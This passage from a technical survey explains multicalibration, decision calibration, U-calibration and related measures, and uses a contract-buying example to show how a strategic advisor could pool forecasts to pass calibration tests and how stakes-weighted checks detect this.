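Some definitions give almost no protection to small groups. In *Online Multivalid Learning*, Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) allow a bias of up to $\alpha T/|S|$ on a set $S$, on the grounds that estimates inevitably get worse as the set gets smaller. With $\alpha=0.01$, 10,000 rounds and 100 high-stakes forecasts of the same value, the permitted bias is 1, which no forecast can exceed. Limiting the bias to 0.05 in this case would require $\alpha=0.0005$. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* also adds up errors without dividing by the size of the group. A user who reads that an advisor has a multicalibration error of 0.01 therefore needs to know which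 definition was used.

All these limits concern true probabilities. Over 100 rounds, chance alone typically moves the observed success rate by about 0.046, so 100 rounds are too few to enforce a tolerance this tight.

### Correcting a past record

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an algorithm that turns any set of forecasts into multicalibrated ones. It first sorts the forecasts into narrow bins and then repeats three steps:

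1. For some group and some bin, compare the average forecast with the average outcome.
2. If they differ by more than the tolerance, shift all the forecasts in that part of the group by the difference, keeping them between 0 and 1.
3. Go back to the first step, and stop when no group and bin has a large enough bias.

The algorithm skips any combination of group and bin that has very few rounds. At the end, it replaces each forecast with the average forecast in its bin.

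It isn't obvious that this ever stops. Groups overlap, so a correction to the high-stakes rounds may upset the calibration of, say, all contracts from one seller. But every correction brings the forecasts closer to the true probabilities overall. Measure the distance by $D=\sum_t (q_t-p_t)^2$, and suppose that the $n$ forecasts in some group and bin are too low by $\delta$ on average. Adding $\delta$ to each of them gives

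$$\sum_t (q_t-p_t-\delta)^2=\sum_t (q_t-p_t)^2-2\delta\cdot n\delta+n\delta^2=\sum_t (q_t-p_t)^2-n\delta^2,$$

where the sums run over the $n$ rounds. So $D$ falls by $n\delta^2$. Moving a forecast that has gone below 0 or above 1 back into that range can only reduce $D$ further. $D$ is at most $T$ at the start and can never be negative. If the algorithm only corrects biases of at least $\alpha$ that affect at least $m$ rounds, it therefore makes at most $T/(m\alpha^2)$ corrections. The argument still works when the algorithm has to estimate the averages, but each correction then makes somewhat less progress.

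In the plan that pools 300 rounds, $D$ starts at 6. Lowering the 100 high-stakes forecasts from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces $D$ by 100 × 0.2² = 4, and raising the 200 routine ones from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces it by the remaining 200 × 0.1² = 2, at which point the forecasts are honest again.

On real data, the algorithm could correct noise. Each correction changes which forecasts fall in which bin, so the algorithm's later queries depend on earlier answers from the same data. Drawing a fresh sample for every query would solve this but take a lot of data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead have the algorithm submit its current average as a guess. If the guess is close enough, the algorithm receives only a confirmation. Otherwise, it receives a deliberately noisy answer. This limits the information the algorithm gets about its sample, so the corrections carry over to new cases.

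The user loses little accuracy by requiring multicalibration. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance from the true probabilities rises by less than $6\alpha$ compared with the original forecasts. When the algorithm changes the forecasts a lot, they become more accurate.

### Correcting forecasts as they arrive

A user who must decide today needs a recalibration layer that works round by round, against an advisor that may adapt to it. If there are only a few groups and they depend only on the context, the layer can be simple. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* describes running a separate copy of an ordinary calibration algorithm for every combination of groups that a round can belong to. For high-stakes and routine rounds, that means two copies. But ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations, and most of the copies will have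 few rounds to learn from. And if a group depends on the forecast, the layer can't select the right copy until it has made the forecast.

Gupta and colleagues solve both problems with one algorithm. In each round, an adversary who has seen the whole history picks the context and the probability of success. The layer sees the context, chooses a forecast (possibly at random), and then sees the outcome. The construction has three parts.

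First, the layer keeps a running total of the error for every group and forecast bin. It combines these totals into one score that grows exponentially as any total moves away from zero, whether up or down, so the score can stay small only if every total stays near zero.

Next, suppose the layer were given the probability of success in the current round. It could forecast that probability, rounded to the nearest available value. The expected error would then be close to zero whatever groups the round belonged to, so the score would hardly rise.

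The layer has no access to the probability, so Gupta and colleagues treat the round as a zero-sum game in which the adversary maximises the score and the layer minimises it. The minimax theorem implies that if the layer has a good reply to each choice the adversary could make, it also has a single way of randomising its forecast that works about equally well against all of them. They also show how to compute that randomisation quickly.

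The layer can treat the advisor's forecast as part of the context, along with the stakes. Against the advisor that pools 300 rounds, it would gradually correct a forecast of 0.5 to about 0.3 when the round has 100 contracts and to 0.6 when it has one. Until then, the user can lose an expected 10 in each high-stakes round. Noarov and colleagues show that the bias in each group can be made to shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds in that group, so it shrinks slowly for a group that rarely comes up.

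### What the advisor can still do inside the group

The last plan in the table, with a forecast of 0.41, changes the same decisions as a forecast of 0.5, and the user loses the same 1,000. But it leaves a bias of only 0.11 in the high-stakes group, a little over twice the typical chance error, compared with more than four times for a forecast of 0.5. Multicalibration measures how far a forecast is from the truth, but the user only needs the forecast to be on the right side of 0.4.

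Even so, limiting the bias limits the loss. If no forecast value in the group has a bias above $\alpha$, the rounds that the user approves at any one value have an average success probability of at least $0.4-\alpha$. Since all the rounds in the group have equal stakes, the user loses at most $\alpha$ per contract by approving. The group has 10,000 contracts, so a tolerance of 0.05 limits the loss to 500, not counting exempt rounds. With a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is 1,000, and the advisor can cause that entire loss by forecasting 0.4 every time.

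An advisor can also still pool rounds within the high-stakes group. Suppose the probability of success is 0.1 in half of these 100 rounds and 0.5 in the other half. An advisor that forecasts 0.3 in all of them is exactly calibrated within the group. The user declines every time, and so gives up an expected gain of 10 in each of the 50 rounds where the probability is 0.5, or 500 in total.

An advisor on commission would not want the user to decline, so it would forecast about 0.403 in the 50 good rounds and in 16 of the bad ones, and 0.1 in the remaining 34. These forecasts are also calibrated, because the average probability in the 66 pooled rounds is 26.6/66, or about 0.403. The user approves all 66, gaining 500 on the good ones and losing 480 on the bad ones, for a net gain of 20 instead of the 500 that honest advice would have earned.

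In both cases the user still does no worse than they would have without an advisor. Knowing only that high-stakes contracts succeed 30% of the time, they would have declined all of them and earned nothing. Exact calibration within a group of equal stakes always provides this guarantee. The best response to each forecast is the best single action for the rounds that received it, so the user's total is at least what any one action would have earned across the whole group. The advisor can withhold useful information, but it can't leave the user worse off than having no advisor, as it could by pooling high-stakes rounds with routine ones.

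### Adding groups, and what only the advisor sees

The obvious remedy for pooling inside a group is to split the group. If the bad half of the high-stakes contracts comes from new sellers and the user records how new each seller is, the user can add "high-stakes contracts from new sellers" to the collection. A forecast of 0.3 in every high-stakes round then has a bias of +0.2 in the new group and −0.2 in the rest of the high-stakes rounds.

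Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore want the collection to be as rich as possible. It might include every group that a combination of four recorded attributes can define, every group that a small decision tree can pick out, or even every group that a computer could efficiently identify from the data. Adding groups requires little extra data, because the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Computation is the harder constraint, because the basic algorithm has to check every group in turn. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any general method for avoiding this would also solve *weak agnostic learning*, the problem of finding a rule that predicts noisy labels slightly better than chance. Computer scientists believe this problem is hard for many kinds of rules.

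Even a long list of groups may allow pooling if it contains the wrong ones. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) notes that multicalibration can in general still allow quite coarse forecasts, but it also constructs a collection of groups that prevents them. In this construction, the rounds are ordered along a single feature, and the probability of success rises steadily with it. The groups form a fairly small family built from intervals of different lengths, and any forecaster that is multicalibrated on them must be close to the true probabilities on average. This requires a larger sample than plain calibration does.

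No collection of groups can cover a feature that only the advisor sees. Suppose only the advisor has read the sellers' private accounts, which distinguish the good contracts from the bad. A group gives each round a weight $g(x,v)$, so two rounds with the same recorded context and the same forecast get the same weight in every group. If the forecast is too high in one round and too low in the other, the errors cancel in every group. If the forecasts are calibrated in every group that the context can define, the user still does at least as well as they could by acting on the context alone. Any further benefit depends on the advisor choosing to share what it knows.

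If the user obtains the accounts later, testing the old forecasts on them is fair if the advisor had the accounts when it made the forecasts. If it did not, a bias in the new group shows that the accounts are informative, but is not evidence about the advisor's honesty. The user should also be wary of searching old records for groups with a large bias. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who finds a set of people who did better than predicted, and ask whether the model overlooked their potential or they were lucky. They hold the forecaster responsible only for groups that it could have identified from the data beforehand.

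### Why the outcome cannot define the group

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with two cities. A year ahead, a forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and the other a 20% chance. It then rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second, as predicted. The mayor of the rainy city complains that the forecaster gave her two sunny days an 80% chance of rain even though they were as sunny as the other city's, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny.

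A user who defines high-stakes rounds as "the ones where we lost a lot of money" is choosing rounds by their outcome, as the mayor did. Every contract in that group failed, so an honest forecast of 0.6 has a bias of 0.6 there, and only forecasts of zero would pass.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, study what happens when people judge forecasters only after extreme events. In one simulation, each outcome is a random draw around a mean that changes from case to case. An honest forecaster knows the mean and reports it, while an "extremist" always adds 2.5 to it. Over 10,000 cases, the honest forecaster has a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. But among roughly the highest 5% of outcomes, the honest forecaster's error is 2.12 and the extremist's is 1.61. The effect is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict. When they are predictable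 enough, the honest forecaster has the lower error even among the extremes.

This has happened outside simulations. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists of involuntary manslaughter, but Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives a more everyday example, in which a shop evaluates its demand forecasts only on days when the strawberries sell out by noon. Even calibrated forecasts will look too low on those days. Forecasters who expect to be judged this way have a reason to exaggerate the chance of extreme events, because nobody checks their forecasts when nothing happens.

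Giving extra weight to bad outcomes causes the same problem as selecting them. Lerch and colleagues show that multiplying a score that rewards honesty by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it reward dishonesty. For a yes-or-no event with true probability $q$, the best report becomes

$$\frac{w_1q}{w_1q+w_0(1-q)},$$

where $w_1$ is the weight on successes and $w_0$ the weight on failures. If failures count ten times as much as successes, an advisor that believes a contract has a 60% chance of success does best by reporting 13%. The user would then decline the routine contracts that they ought to buy.

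Grouping by the forecast does not cause this problem, because calibration already conditions on the forecast. A group function may therefore depend on $x$ and $v$ but not on $y$.

### Who decides what counts as high-stakes

Small mistakes in labelling can undo the protection. Suppose the user wrongly marks 50 of the 9,900 routine rounds as high-stakes. The advisor can now forecast 0.4 in all 150 marked rounds. The expected number of successes is 100 × 0.3 + 50 × 0.6 = 60, exactly 40%, so the group is calibrated and the user loses 1,000 on the real high-stakes rounds. Setting the threshold for "high-stakes" too low has the same effect, because it lets in low-stakes rounds with a higher chance of success. Weighting rounds by their number of contracts prevents this, because the 50 routine rounds then have almost no weight and the weighted bias is 0.0985. Several overlapping groups, such as "10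 or more contracts" and "100 or more", would also help.

The opposite mistake, marking high-stakes rounds as routine, does damage in proportion to the number of rounds mislabeled. If the user marks 20 high-stakes rounds as routine, the advisor can conceal its miscalibration on them by forecasting 0.4 both there and in ten real routine rounds, and the user loses 200.

Sometimes nobody knows the stakes until the outcome arrives. A bank that guarantees a company's credit line owes more if the company fails, because a company in trouble will usually have borrowed more by then. Calibrated forecasts of success are then not enough to choose well. Suppose the price is 0.4 and the purchase turns out to involve one contract if it succeeds and three if it fails. At a success probability of 0.6, approving earns an expected 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 × 0.4 = −0.12, even though an honest forecast is well above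 the price. Grouping rounds by an estimate of the stakes written down in advance only makes the test fair. To choose well, the user needs a forecast of the payoff itself. The methods of Noarov and colleagues allow for this, since they cover forecasts of several quantities at once, including the payoff of each action.

The order of events within a round also matters, because a seller who decides how many contracts to offer after the advisor has spoken may be acting on bad news that only the seller has. An honest advisor would then look too optimistic whenever the offer is large. This pattern gives the user reason to be suspicious of large offers, but it doesn't show that the advisor lied. To test the advisor's honesty, the user has to fix the stakes before the forecast and show them to the advisor.

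An advisor that can influence the stakes can avoid the test. It might suggest buying 100 contracts in ten lots of 10, each below the threshold for the high-stakes group. If all ten lots depend on the same event, the record also includes one outcome ten times. The user can prevent this by adding up the stakes for each event before assigning it to a group. If the advisor writes the descriptions that the user relies on to sort the contracts, it can also move rounds between groups by describing them differently, so the information that defines the groups has to come from another source.

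An advisor that chooses which deals the user sees can also pad the high-stakes group with good ones. If it finds 50 more deals of 100 contracts that each succeed with probability 0.6, it can forecast 0.4 in all 150 high-stakes rounds and be calibrated. This padding is expensive for the advisor because the good deals now have to be as large as the bad ones. The user gains 1,000 on the good deals and loses 1,000 on the bad ones, so they end up with the same amount as if they had declined every deal, which is 1,000 less than they would have had with honest advice.

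## Decision calibration: testing the rounds in which advice determines the action

The user in the contract example either buys or declines based on the forecast. Forecasts of 0.41 and 0.6 both lead to a purchase, and forecasts of 0.1 and 0.39 both lead the user to decline. Multicalibration checks every forecast value separately, which is more than this user needs. *Decision calibration* instead groups the rounds by action and requires the average forecast to match the average outcome within each group.

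### Two definitions

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "decision calibration" in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*. They consider a company that sells one prediction model to many buyers, such as a model that estimates the probability of each of several diseases from a photograph of a skin lesion. The hospitals that buy it offer different treatments and weigh mistakes differently, and they can't see how the company trained the model.

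Let $u(a,y)$ be the payoff from action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, and let a decision rule $\delta$ turn each forecast into an action. Forecasts are decision calibrated for a class of payoff functions if

$$\mathbb{E}[u(\delta(p),\hat y)]=\mathbb{E}[u(\delta(p),y)]$$

for every $u$ in the class and every rule $\delta$ that is the best response under some payoff function in the class. On the right, $y$ is the real outcome. On the left, $\hat y$ is a hypothetical outcome drawn at random with the forecast probability, so the user can work out the left-hand side before seeing any real outcomes.

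This gives the user two guarantees. First, the user knows in advance the average payoff from following the advice, which matters to a hospital that may never find out what happened to some of its patients. Second, the user can't gain by acting as if they had some other payoff function from the class. By the equation, the real average payoff of each such rule equals its forecast payoff, and the user's own best response has the highest forecast payoff by definition. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) call these guarantees "no surprises" and "no regrets" in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*.

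The definition is weak if the class is small. Suppose it contains only the contract user's payoffs, with one contract per round, and the advisor always forecasts 0.3 when the true probability is 0.6. The user declines everything, expects to earn nothing and does earn nothing, so the two sides of the equation agree. Yet the user has passed up 0.2 per round. Noarov and colleagues rule this out with a stronger version, which requires zero bias given the action that the forecast leads to. For every action $a$,

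$$\sum_{t:\,a_t=a}(p_t-y_t)=0,$$

where $a_t$ is the best response to $p_t$. The approximate version allows an error that grows with the number of rounds in which the user takes action $a$. The declined rounds in this example have a bias of −0.3, so the advisor fails.

The difference disappears when the class includes every payoff function with a given number of actions. Zhao and colleagues show that the forecasts must then have zero bias in the rounds assigned to each action, under every possible best-response rule. With two actions and a yes-or-no outcome, this means that for every threshold, the forecasts at or above it have zero bias. The rounds with a forecast of exactly $v$ are those at or above $v$ minus those above $v$, so they must have zero bias too. Exact decision calibration for all two-action users is therefore the same as plain calibration.

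Decision calibration for a single user is a weaker requirement than calibration at every forecast value, and it is less affected by chance. An honest advisor that spreads 10,000 rounds evenly over 100 forecast values shows an ECE of roughly 0.03 from chance alone. If the user instead groups the rounds by which of two actions the forecast leads to, with a threshold of 0.4, the error falls to about 0.005, because most of the random errors within each group cancel before the user takes absolute values.

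Decision calibration reduces the number of checks much more when the advisor forecasts several things at once. An advisor that forecasts ten outcomes, each to the nearest 10%, has about 26 billion possible forecasts, and full calibration sets a condition for each. A user with five actions only has to check ten averages per action, or 50 in total.

### The proof that swap regret is small

*Swap regret* is what the user would have gained by replacing each action with the best alternative every time they took it. For example, they might have done better by declining every time they approved. Noarov and colleagues prove that decision calibration limits this regret if payoffs are linear in the outcome. Payoffs are always linear for a yes-or-no outcome, because the expected payoff at probability $p$ is $u(a,p)=(1-p)\,u(a,0)+p\,u(a,1)$.

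Let $S_a$ be the set of rounds in which the user took action $a$, $n_a$ the number of these rounds, $\bar p_a$ their average forecast and $\bar y_a$ their average outcome.

1. Suppose the user had taken action $b$ in all these rounds instead. Because payoffs are linear, the total gain depends only on the average outcome:
$$\sum_{t\in S_a}\bigl[u(b,y_t)-u(a,y_t)\bigr]=n_a\bigl[u(b,\bar y_a)-u(a,\bar y_a)\bigr].$$
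2. Replace the average outcome with the average forecast. If no action's payoff changes by more than $L$ between failure and success, each of the two payoffs moves by at most $L\,|\bar p_a-\bar y_a|$. The gain is therefore at most
$$n_a\bigl[u(b,\bar p_a)-u(a,\bar p_a)\bigr]+2L\,n_a\,|\bar p_a-\bar y_a|.$$
3. In every one of these rounds the user chose $a$ because $u(a,p_t)\ge u(b,p_t)$. Averaging over the rounds gives $u(a,\bar p_a)\ge u(b,\bar p_a)$, so the first term is zero or negative.

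Only the second term is left. Adding it up over all actions gives

$$\text{total swap regret}\;\le\;2L\sum_a\Bigl|\sum_{t\in S_a}(p_t-y_t)\Bigr|.$$

If the forecasts have zero bias given each action, the user has no swap regret. In the contract example with one contract per round, declining always yields 0 and approving has $L=1$, so the factor of $2L$ drops to 1. If the average error over 10,000 rounds is 0.01, the regret is then at most 100.

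### The loss is at most stakes times bias

For the contract user, there is a more direct bound that keeps track of the stakes. The user approves only when $p_t\ge 0.4$, so $0.4-y_t\le p_t-y_t$ in every approved round. Multiplying by the stakes and adding up over any set $A$ of approved rounds gives

$$\sum_{t\in A}s_t\,(0.4-y_t)\;\le\;\sum_{t\in A}s_t\,(p_t-y_t).$$

The left-hand side is what the user lost by approving these rounds rather than declining them. When all the rounds in $A$ have the same stakes $s$, the right-hand side is $s$ times the number of rounds times the bias.

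For the 100 high-stakes rounds, a forecast of 0.4 gives a bound of 1,000, which equals the user's expected loss. A forecast of 0.5 raises the bound to 2,000 but doesn't change the loss, because the user takes the same action. By a similar argument, the gain the user missed in declined rounds is at most the sum of $s_t\,(y_t-p_t)$ over those rounds.

The overall bias across approved rounds is a less useful guide to the loss, because the errors could be concentrated in the rounds with the highest stakes.

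### Why the plain test misses pooling

Consider again the advisor that pools 300 rounds at a forecast of 0.5. Every forecast is at least 0.4, so the user approves all 10,000 rounds. The forecasts add up to

$$300\times 0.5+9{,}700\times 0.6=5{,}970,$$

and the expected number of successes is

$$100\times 0.3+9{,}900\times 0.6=5{,}970.$$

The bias is zero among the approved rounds and there are no declined rounds to check, so the advisor passes even though the user loses 1,000. An advisor that forecasts 0.597 every time also passes.

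The proof above doesn't apply here because it requires the same payoff function in every round. When stakes and outcomes are correlated, its first step fails, just as the no-regret argument for plain calibration did. Zhao and colleagues assume that payoffs do not depend on the features of a case. They also warn against reading their equation as a guarantee about individual decisions. A hospital can rely on it for its patients as a whole, but can't use it to promise any one patient a low expected loss.

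The plain test even makes the advisor's work easier, because the errors no longer have to cancel within a single forecast value. The advisor could forecast 0.5 in the 100 high-stakes rounds, 0.4 in 100 routine rounds and 0.6 in the remaining routine rounds. These forecasts also add up to 5,970. Checking each forecast value would show that only 30% of the rounds with a forecast of 0.5 end in success, but checking by action does not.

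This freedom doesn't let the advisor cause any new harm to a single user. Zhao and colleagues prove that forecasts decision calibrated for all users with a given number of actions can be made fully calibrated, without changing a given user's decisions, by replacing each forecast with the average forecast for the action it leads to. The same method works for one user under Noarov and colleagues' version. In the approved rounds the average forecast is at least 0.4, so the user still approves. So any set of decisions an advisor can obtain while passing the exact decision test could also come from calibrated forecasts.

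### Two ways to include the stakes

The first repair is to check each combination of action and stakes level separately. The contract example has four combinations: approved and declined rounds with 100 contracts, and approved and declined rounds with one. Noarov and colleagues' framework allows this because the sets of rounds on which it requires zero bias can depend on the context as well as the forecast. Stakes are constant within each combination, so the proof holds again. When the advisor pools 300 rounds, this check detects the same bias of 0.2 in the high-stakes rounds as multicalibration does.

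The second repair is to keep sorting by action alone but multiply each error by the stakes. The advisor that pools 300 rounds is 0.2 too high on 10,000 high-stakes contracts and 0.1 too low on 200 routine ones. Dividing by the total number of approved contracts gives

$$\frac{10{,}000\times 0.2-200\times 0.1}{19{,}900}\approx 0.10,$$

about four times the typical chance error in this weighted average.

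| Advisor's plan | Bias in approved rounds | Bias in approved high-stakes rounds | Stakes-weighted bias in approved rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | no such rounds | 0 |
| Spending slack at 0.5 | +0.002 | +0.2 | +0.101 |
| Pooling 300 rounds at 0.5 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.099 |
| Pooling all rounds at 0.597 | 0 | +0.297 | +0.148 |
| Pooling 158 rounds at 0.41 | 0 | +0.11 | +0.055 |
| Pooling 5,100 rounds at 0.4 | −0.099 | +0.1 | 0 |

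The last plan shows a weakness of the second repair. The advisor forecasts 0.4 in all 100 high-stakes rounds and in 5,000 routine ones. This forecast is 0.1 too high on the 10,000 high-stakes contracts and 0.2 too low on the 5,000 routine ones, so the weighted errors cancel exactly, and the user loses the same 1,000 as before. Weighting still makes pooling much harder, since without it the advisor needed only 50 routine rounds to offset the errors in the same 100 high-stakes rounds. If each high-stakes round offered 1,000 contracts, the routine rounds could offset the errors in only 19 high-stakes rounds.

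This last plan fails the plain test, because 5,000 routine forecasts are far too low. An advisor that passes both the plain test and the weighted test must be unbiased at each of the two stakes levels. Let $E_h$ and $E_r$ be the total errors in the approved high-stakes and routine rounds. The plain test requires $E_h+E_r=0$, and the weighted test requires $100E_h+E_r=0$. Subtracting gives $99E_h=0$, so both errors are zero. With more than two stakes levels, errors can cancel in both tests at once, so the user has to check each level separately.

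### Forecasting payoffs instead of outcomes

Weighting errors by stakes tests the advisor's implied forecast of the payoff. A forecast of $p_t$ implies a payoff of $s_t\,(p_t-0.4)$ from approving, and the actual payoff is $s_t\,(y_t-0.4)$. The difference is $s_t\,(p_t-y_t)$, which is the stakes-weighted error. If the weighted bias among the approved rounds is zero, the user earns exactly what the forecasts implied for those rounds.

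Noarov and colleagues build a general method, *predict-then-act*, on this idea. The forecaster predicts the payoff of every available action, and the user takes the action with the highest predicted payoff. For each action, the predictions must have zero bias over the rounds in which the user chooses it. Payoffs are linear in themselves, so the swap-regret proof still applies, with regret measured in money instead of unweighted successes.

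The method also works when the stakes depend on the outcome. The purchase described earlier involves one contract if it succeeds and three if it fails. An honest payoff forecast is therefore negative even when the probability of success is 0.6, and the user correctly declines.

The plan in the last row of the table still satisfies zero bias in payoffs. Its payoff forecasts total 0 for the high-stakes rounds and 980 for the routine ones, and the user earns 980 as forecast. The user also has no swap regret, since declining everything would have earned nothing. The user would have to evaluate large and small purchases separately to see that honest advice would have earned 1,980.

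A recalibration layer can enforce these conditions instead of just testing them. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm uses a past record to find the best-response rule with the largest total bias, then shifts the forecasts for each action by that action's average error. It repeats these steps because shifting a forecast can change the action it leads to.

Noarov and colleagues' algorithm does this as forecasts arrive. Like the online algorithm for multicalibration, it keeps running totals of past errors and may randomise its forecasts, but it needs totals only for each action, or for each combination of action and stakes level.

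### An advisor with many users

An advisor that serves thousands of users can't check each one's decisions if it doesn't know their payoffs. Several measures therefore take the worst case over all payoff functions. *U-calibration*, which Kleinberg and co-authors introduced in 2023, compares the user's payoff from following the forecasts with the payoff from always forecasting the overall success rate. The measure is the largest shortfall across all payoff functions with values between 0 and 1.

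Hu and Wu show that forecasts can have zero U-calibration error without being calibrated. Suppose a forecaster says 25% whenever failure is certain and 75% whenever success is certain, and each case occurs half the time. These forecasts are badly miscalibrated, but every user does at least as well with them as with a constant 50%.

Hu and Wu's own measure, the *calibration decision loss* (CDL), uses a stricter comparison, with a user who replaces each forecast with the success rate observed after it. CDL is the largest loss per round in this comparison across all payoffs between 0 and 1. It is at most twice the ECE. It is also at least the square of the ECE, so it is zero only if the forecasts are calibrated.

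CDL can be close to that lower limit because errors affect a user's decisions only near that user's thresholds. Suppose an advisor uses 100 forecast values equally often and each is 0.01 too high, so the ECE is 0.01. A user with a single threshold makes wrong decisions only when the forecast is just above it and the true rate is just below. This happens in about 1% of rounds, with a loss of at most about 0.01 each time, so the average loss is around 0.0001.

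This is also why a forecaster can reduce CDL faster than ECE. Hu and Wu give an algorithm whose expected CDL after $T$ rounds is of order $\log T/\sqrt T$, whatever the outcomes. No algorithm can guarantee that ECE shrinks faster than $T^{-0.472}$.

Auditing CDL from a past record is harder. If the advisor never repeats a forecast exactly, each forecast value has only one outcome, which is too little to estimate the success rate that should replace it. Gopalan and colleagues prove that no finite sample is enough to estimate CDL in general. They make the problem manageable by limiting how the user may adjust the forecasts. If the adjustment must be *monotone*, meaning that it never reverses the order of two forecasts, an auditor can estimate the possible gain from a reasonable sample. Requiring only that the adjustment be smooth does not help, because a smooth function can still rise and fall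 many times.

The monotone restriction works better for a forecaster that makes honest mistakes than for one that is hiding something. In the earlier case, half the high-stakes contracts have a success probability of 0.5 and half have 0.1. The advisor can forecast 0.4 in the 50 good rounds, 0.4125 in 16 bad ones and 0.1 in the rest. The forecasts in the 66 approved rounds average about 0.403, which matches the true average, so the advisor passes the decision test. A user who noticed that 0.4125 marks bad rounds could decline those 16 and save 480. But no monotone adjustment lets the user approve at 0.4 and decline at 0.4125, so an audit limited to such adjustments finds nothing for this user to gain. Gopalan and colleagues also analyse a broader class of adjustments, in which the forecasts adjusted to any given level or above must form a limited number of intervals. Allowing one interval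 is enough to find the problem here, since the user can then approve only when the forecast is in a narrow band around 0.4.

These measures cover every possible user, but only if the user's payoff function stays the same from round to round. Both pooled plans in the contract example therefore have a CDL and a U-calibration error of zero, because their forecasts are calibrated.

Scaling a user's payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 does not solve the problem of unequal stakes. A purchase of 100 contracts pays between −40 and +60, so the user must divide all payoffs by 100. A guarantee that the user loses at most 0.01 per round on this scale allows a loss of 1 per round in real money, while honest advice earns the contract user only 0.198 per round. Zhao and colleagues' approximate definition has the same limitation, because the error it allows is proportional to the largest possible loss.

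*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) extends this approach to compare any two forecasters. Its *informativeness gap* is the most that any user can gain by relying on one forecaster instead of the other, provided the user's payoff from each action differs by at most 1 between success and failure. U-calibration and CDL are special cases. In one comparison, the first forecaster always says 50%. The second almost always knows whether it will rain, but on rare occasions it says 49% when the true chance is 51%, or the reverse. The second forecaster is miscalibrated, yet every user does at least as well with it as with the first.

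By Feng and colleagues' formula, the honest contract advisor has an advantage of only 0.006 per round over an advisor that always forecasts 0.597. But the contract user gains 0.1 per round from honest advice, about 17 times as much, because each high-stakes round carries 100 times the payoff the formula allows.

A provider that knows its users' payoffs can do better. Noarov and colleagues' method can cover many users at once, because the permitted error grows only with the logarithm of the number of conditions, and those conditions could include every user's stakes levels. But stakes differ between users even for the same event. A forecast that a company will default might be routine for one lender and decisive for another, so a provider that doesn't know who relies on its forecasts can't know which rounds to check most closely.

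### Letting the user answer back

Collina and colleagues use similar conditions to study conversations in which a model and a human, such as a doctor, try to agree on a forecast. The model may have learned from far more patients, but the doctor can see things that are hard to enter as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. Each day they take turns stating a probability until their probabilities differ by less than $\varepsilon$, and then they see the outcome.

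*Conversation calibration* requires each party's forecasts to be calibrated given what the other party has just said. For example, on the days when the doctor says 30% and the model then replies 60%, the patient must have the condition 60% of the time. This applies separately to each turn of the conversation, but it ignores earlier messages from the same day, which keeps the number of constraints manageable.

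If both parties meet this requirement, they agree within about $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ messages on all but a fraction $\delta$ of days. The proof tracks the average squared error. When a new forecast differs from the previous one by at least $\varepsilon$ and is calibrated given that previous forecast, it reduces the squared error on those days by at least $\varepsilon^2$ on average. As long as more than a fraction $\delta$ of conversations continue, each message reduces the overall average by at least $\varepsilon^2\delta$. The average starts at 1 or less and can't go below zero, so it can fall by this amount at most $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ times.

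The parties can exchange recommended actions instead of probabilities. *Conversation decision calibration* then requires each party's forecasts to have zero bias given its own recommendation and the other party's last one. Two parties agree when each considers the other's action at most $\varepsilon$ worse than its own. Every disagreement raises the average payoff by at least $\varepsilon$ on the days it occurs. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the limit falls to about $1/(\varepsilon\delta)$ messages. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the limit is 1,000 messages for actions, compared with 10,000 for probabilities.

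These worst-case limits require a long history. When the parties exchange probabilities, Collina and colleagues' algorithm for making a model conversation-calibrated guarantees the result after a number of days proportional to $1/(\varepsilon^6\delta^3)$. For the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, that is a trillion days, ignoring constants.

The conditions would help the contract user if the user knows that purchases of 100 contracts succeed only 30% of the time and answers "decline" whenever one comes up. An advisor that keeps replying "approve" with a forecast of 0.597 then has a bias of 0.297 on those days. The user's replies separate the high-stakes rounds from the routine ones, even though the definition doesn't mention stakes.

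The exempt fraction $\delta$ is more of a concern. Collina and colleagues count every day equally and average the improvement in accuracy or payoff over days. With $\delta=0.01$ and 10,000 days, the 100 days without agreement could be the 100 high-stakes ones. They assume that both parties act in good faith, so there is no particular reason for the failures to fall on the most important days. An advisor with its own aims could satisfy the same calibration conditions and still prolong the disagreement on those days.

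Weighting by stakes fixes this part of the guarantee. If the errors in the action version have zero bias when multiplied by the stakes, each message raises the stakes-weighted payoff by at least $\varepsilon\delta$ while more than a fraction $\delta$ of the total stakes remains in dispute. The limit on the number of messages is unchanged, but the exemption now covers 1% of the stakes instead of 1% of the days. In the contract example, 1% of the stakes is 199 contracts, enough for only one high-stakes round.

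## Outcome indistinguishability: choosing the tests an auditor may run

If an advisor's forecasts were the true probabilities, anyone could use them to simulate a record that looked like the real one. For a contract with a forecast of 0.6, a computer would draw a success with probability 0.6 and a failure otherwise. The checks by group, by action and by stakes all test for differences between real and simulated outcomes. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) turns this comparison into a general requirement and lets the auditor choose the checks.

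A test, or *distinguisher*, receives the details of a round, $x_t$, together with an outcome, and either accepts or rejects. The outcome may be the real one, $y_t$, or a simulated one, $\hat y_t$, which is 1 with probability $p_t$. The forecasts are *outcome indistinguishable* for a class of tests $\mathcal A$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ if

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(x_t,y_t)=1]-\Pr[A(x_t,\hat y_t)=1]\bigr|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }A\in\mathcal A,$$

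where 1 means "accept" and $t$ is a round picked at random. The left-hand side is the test's *advantage*.

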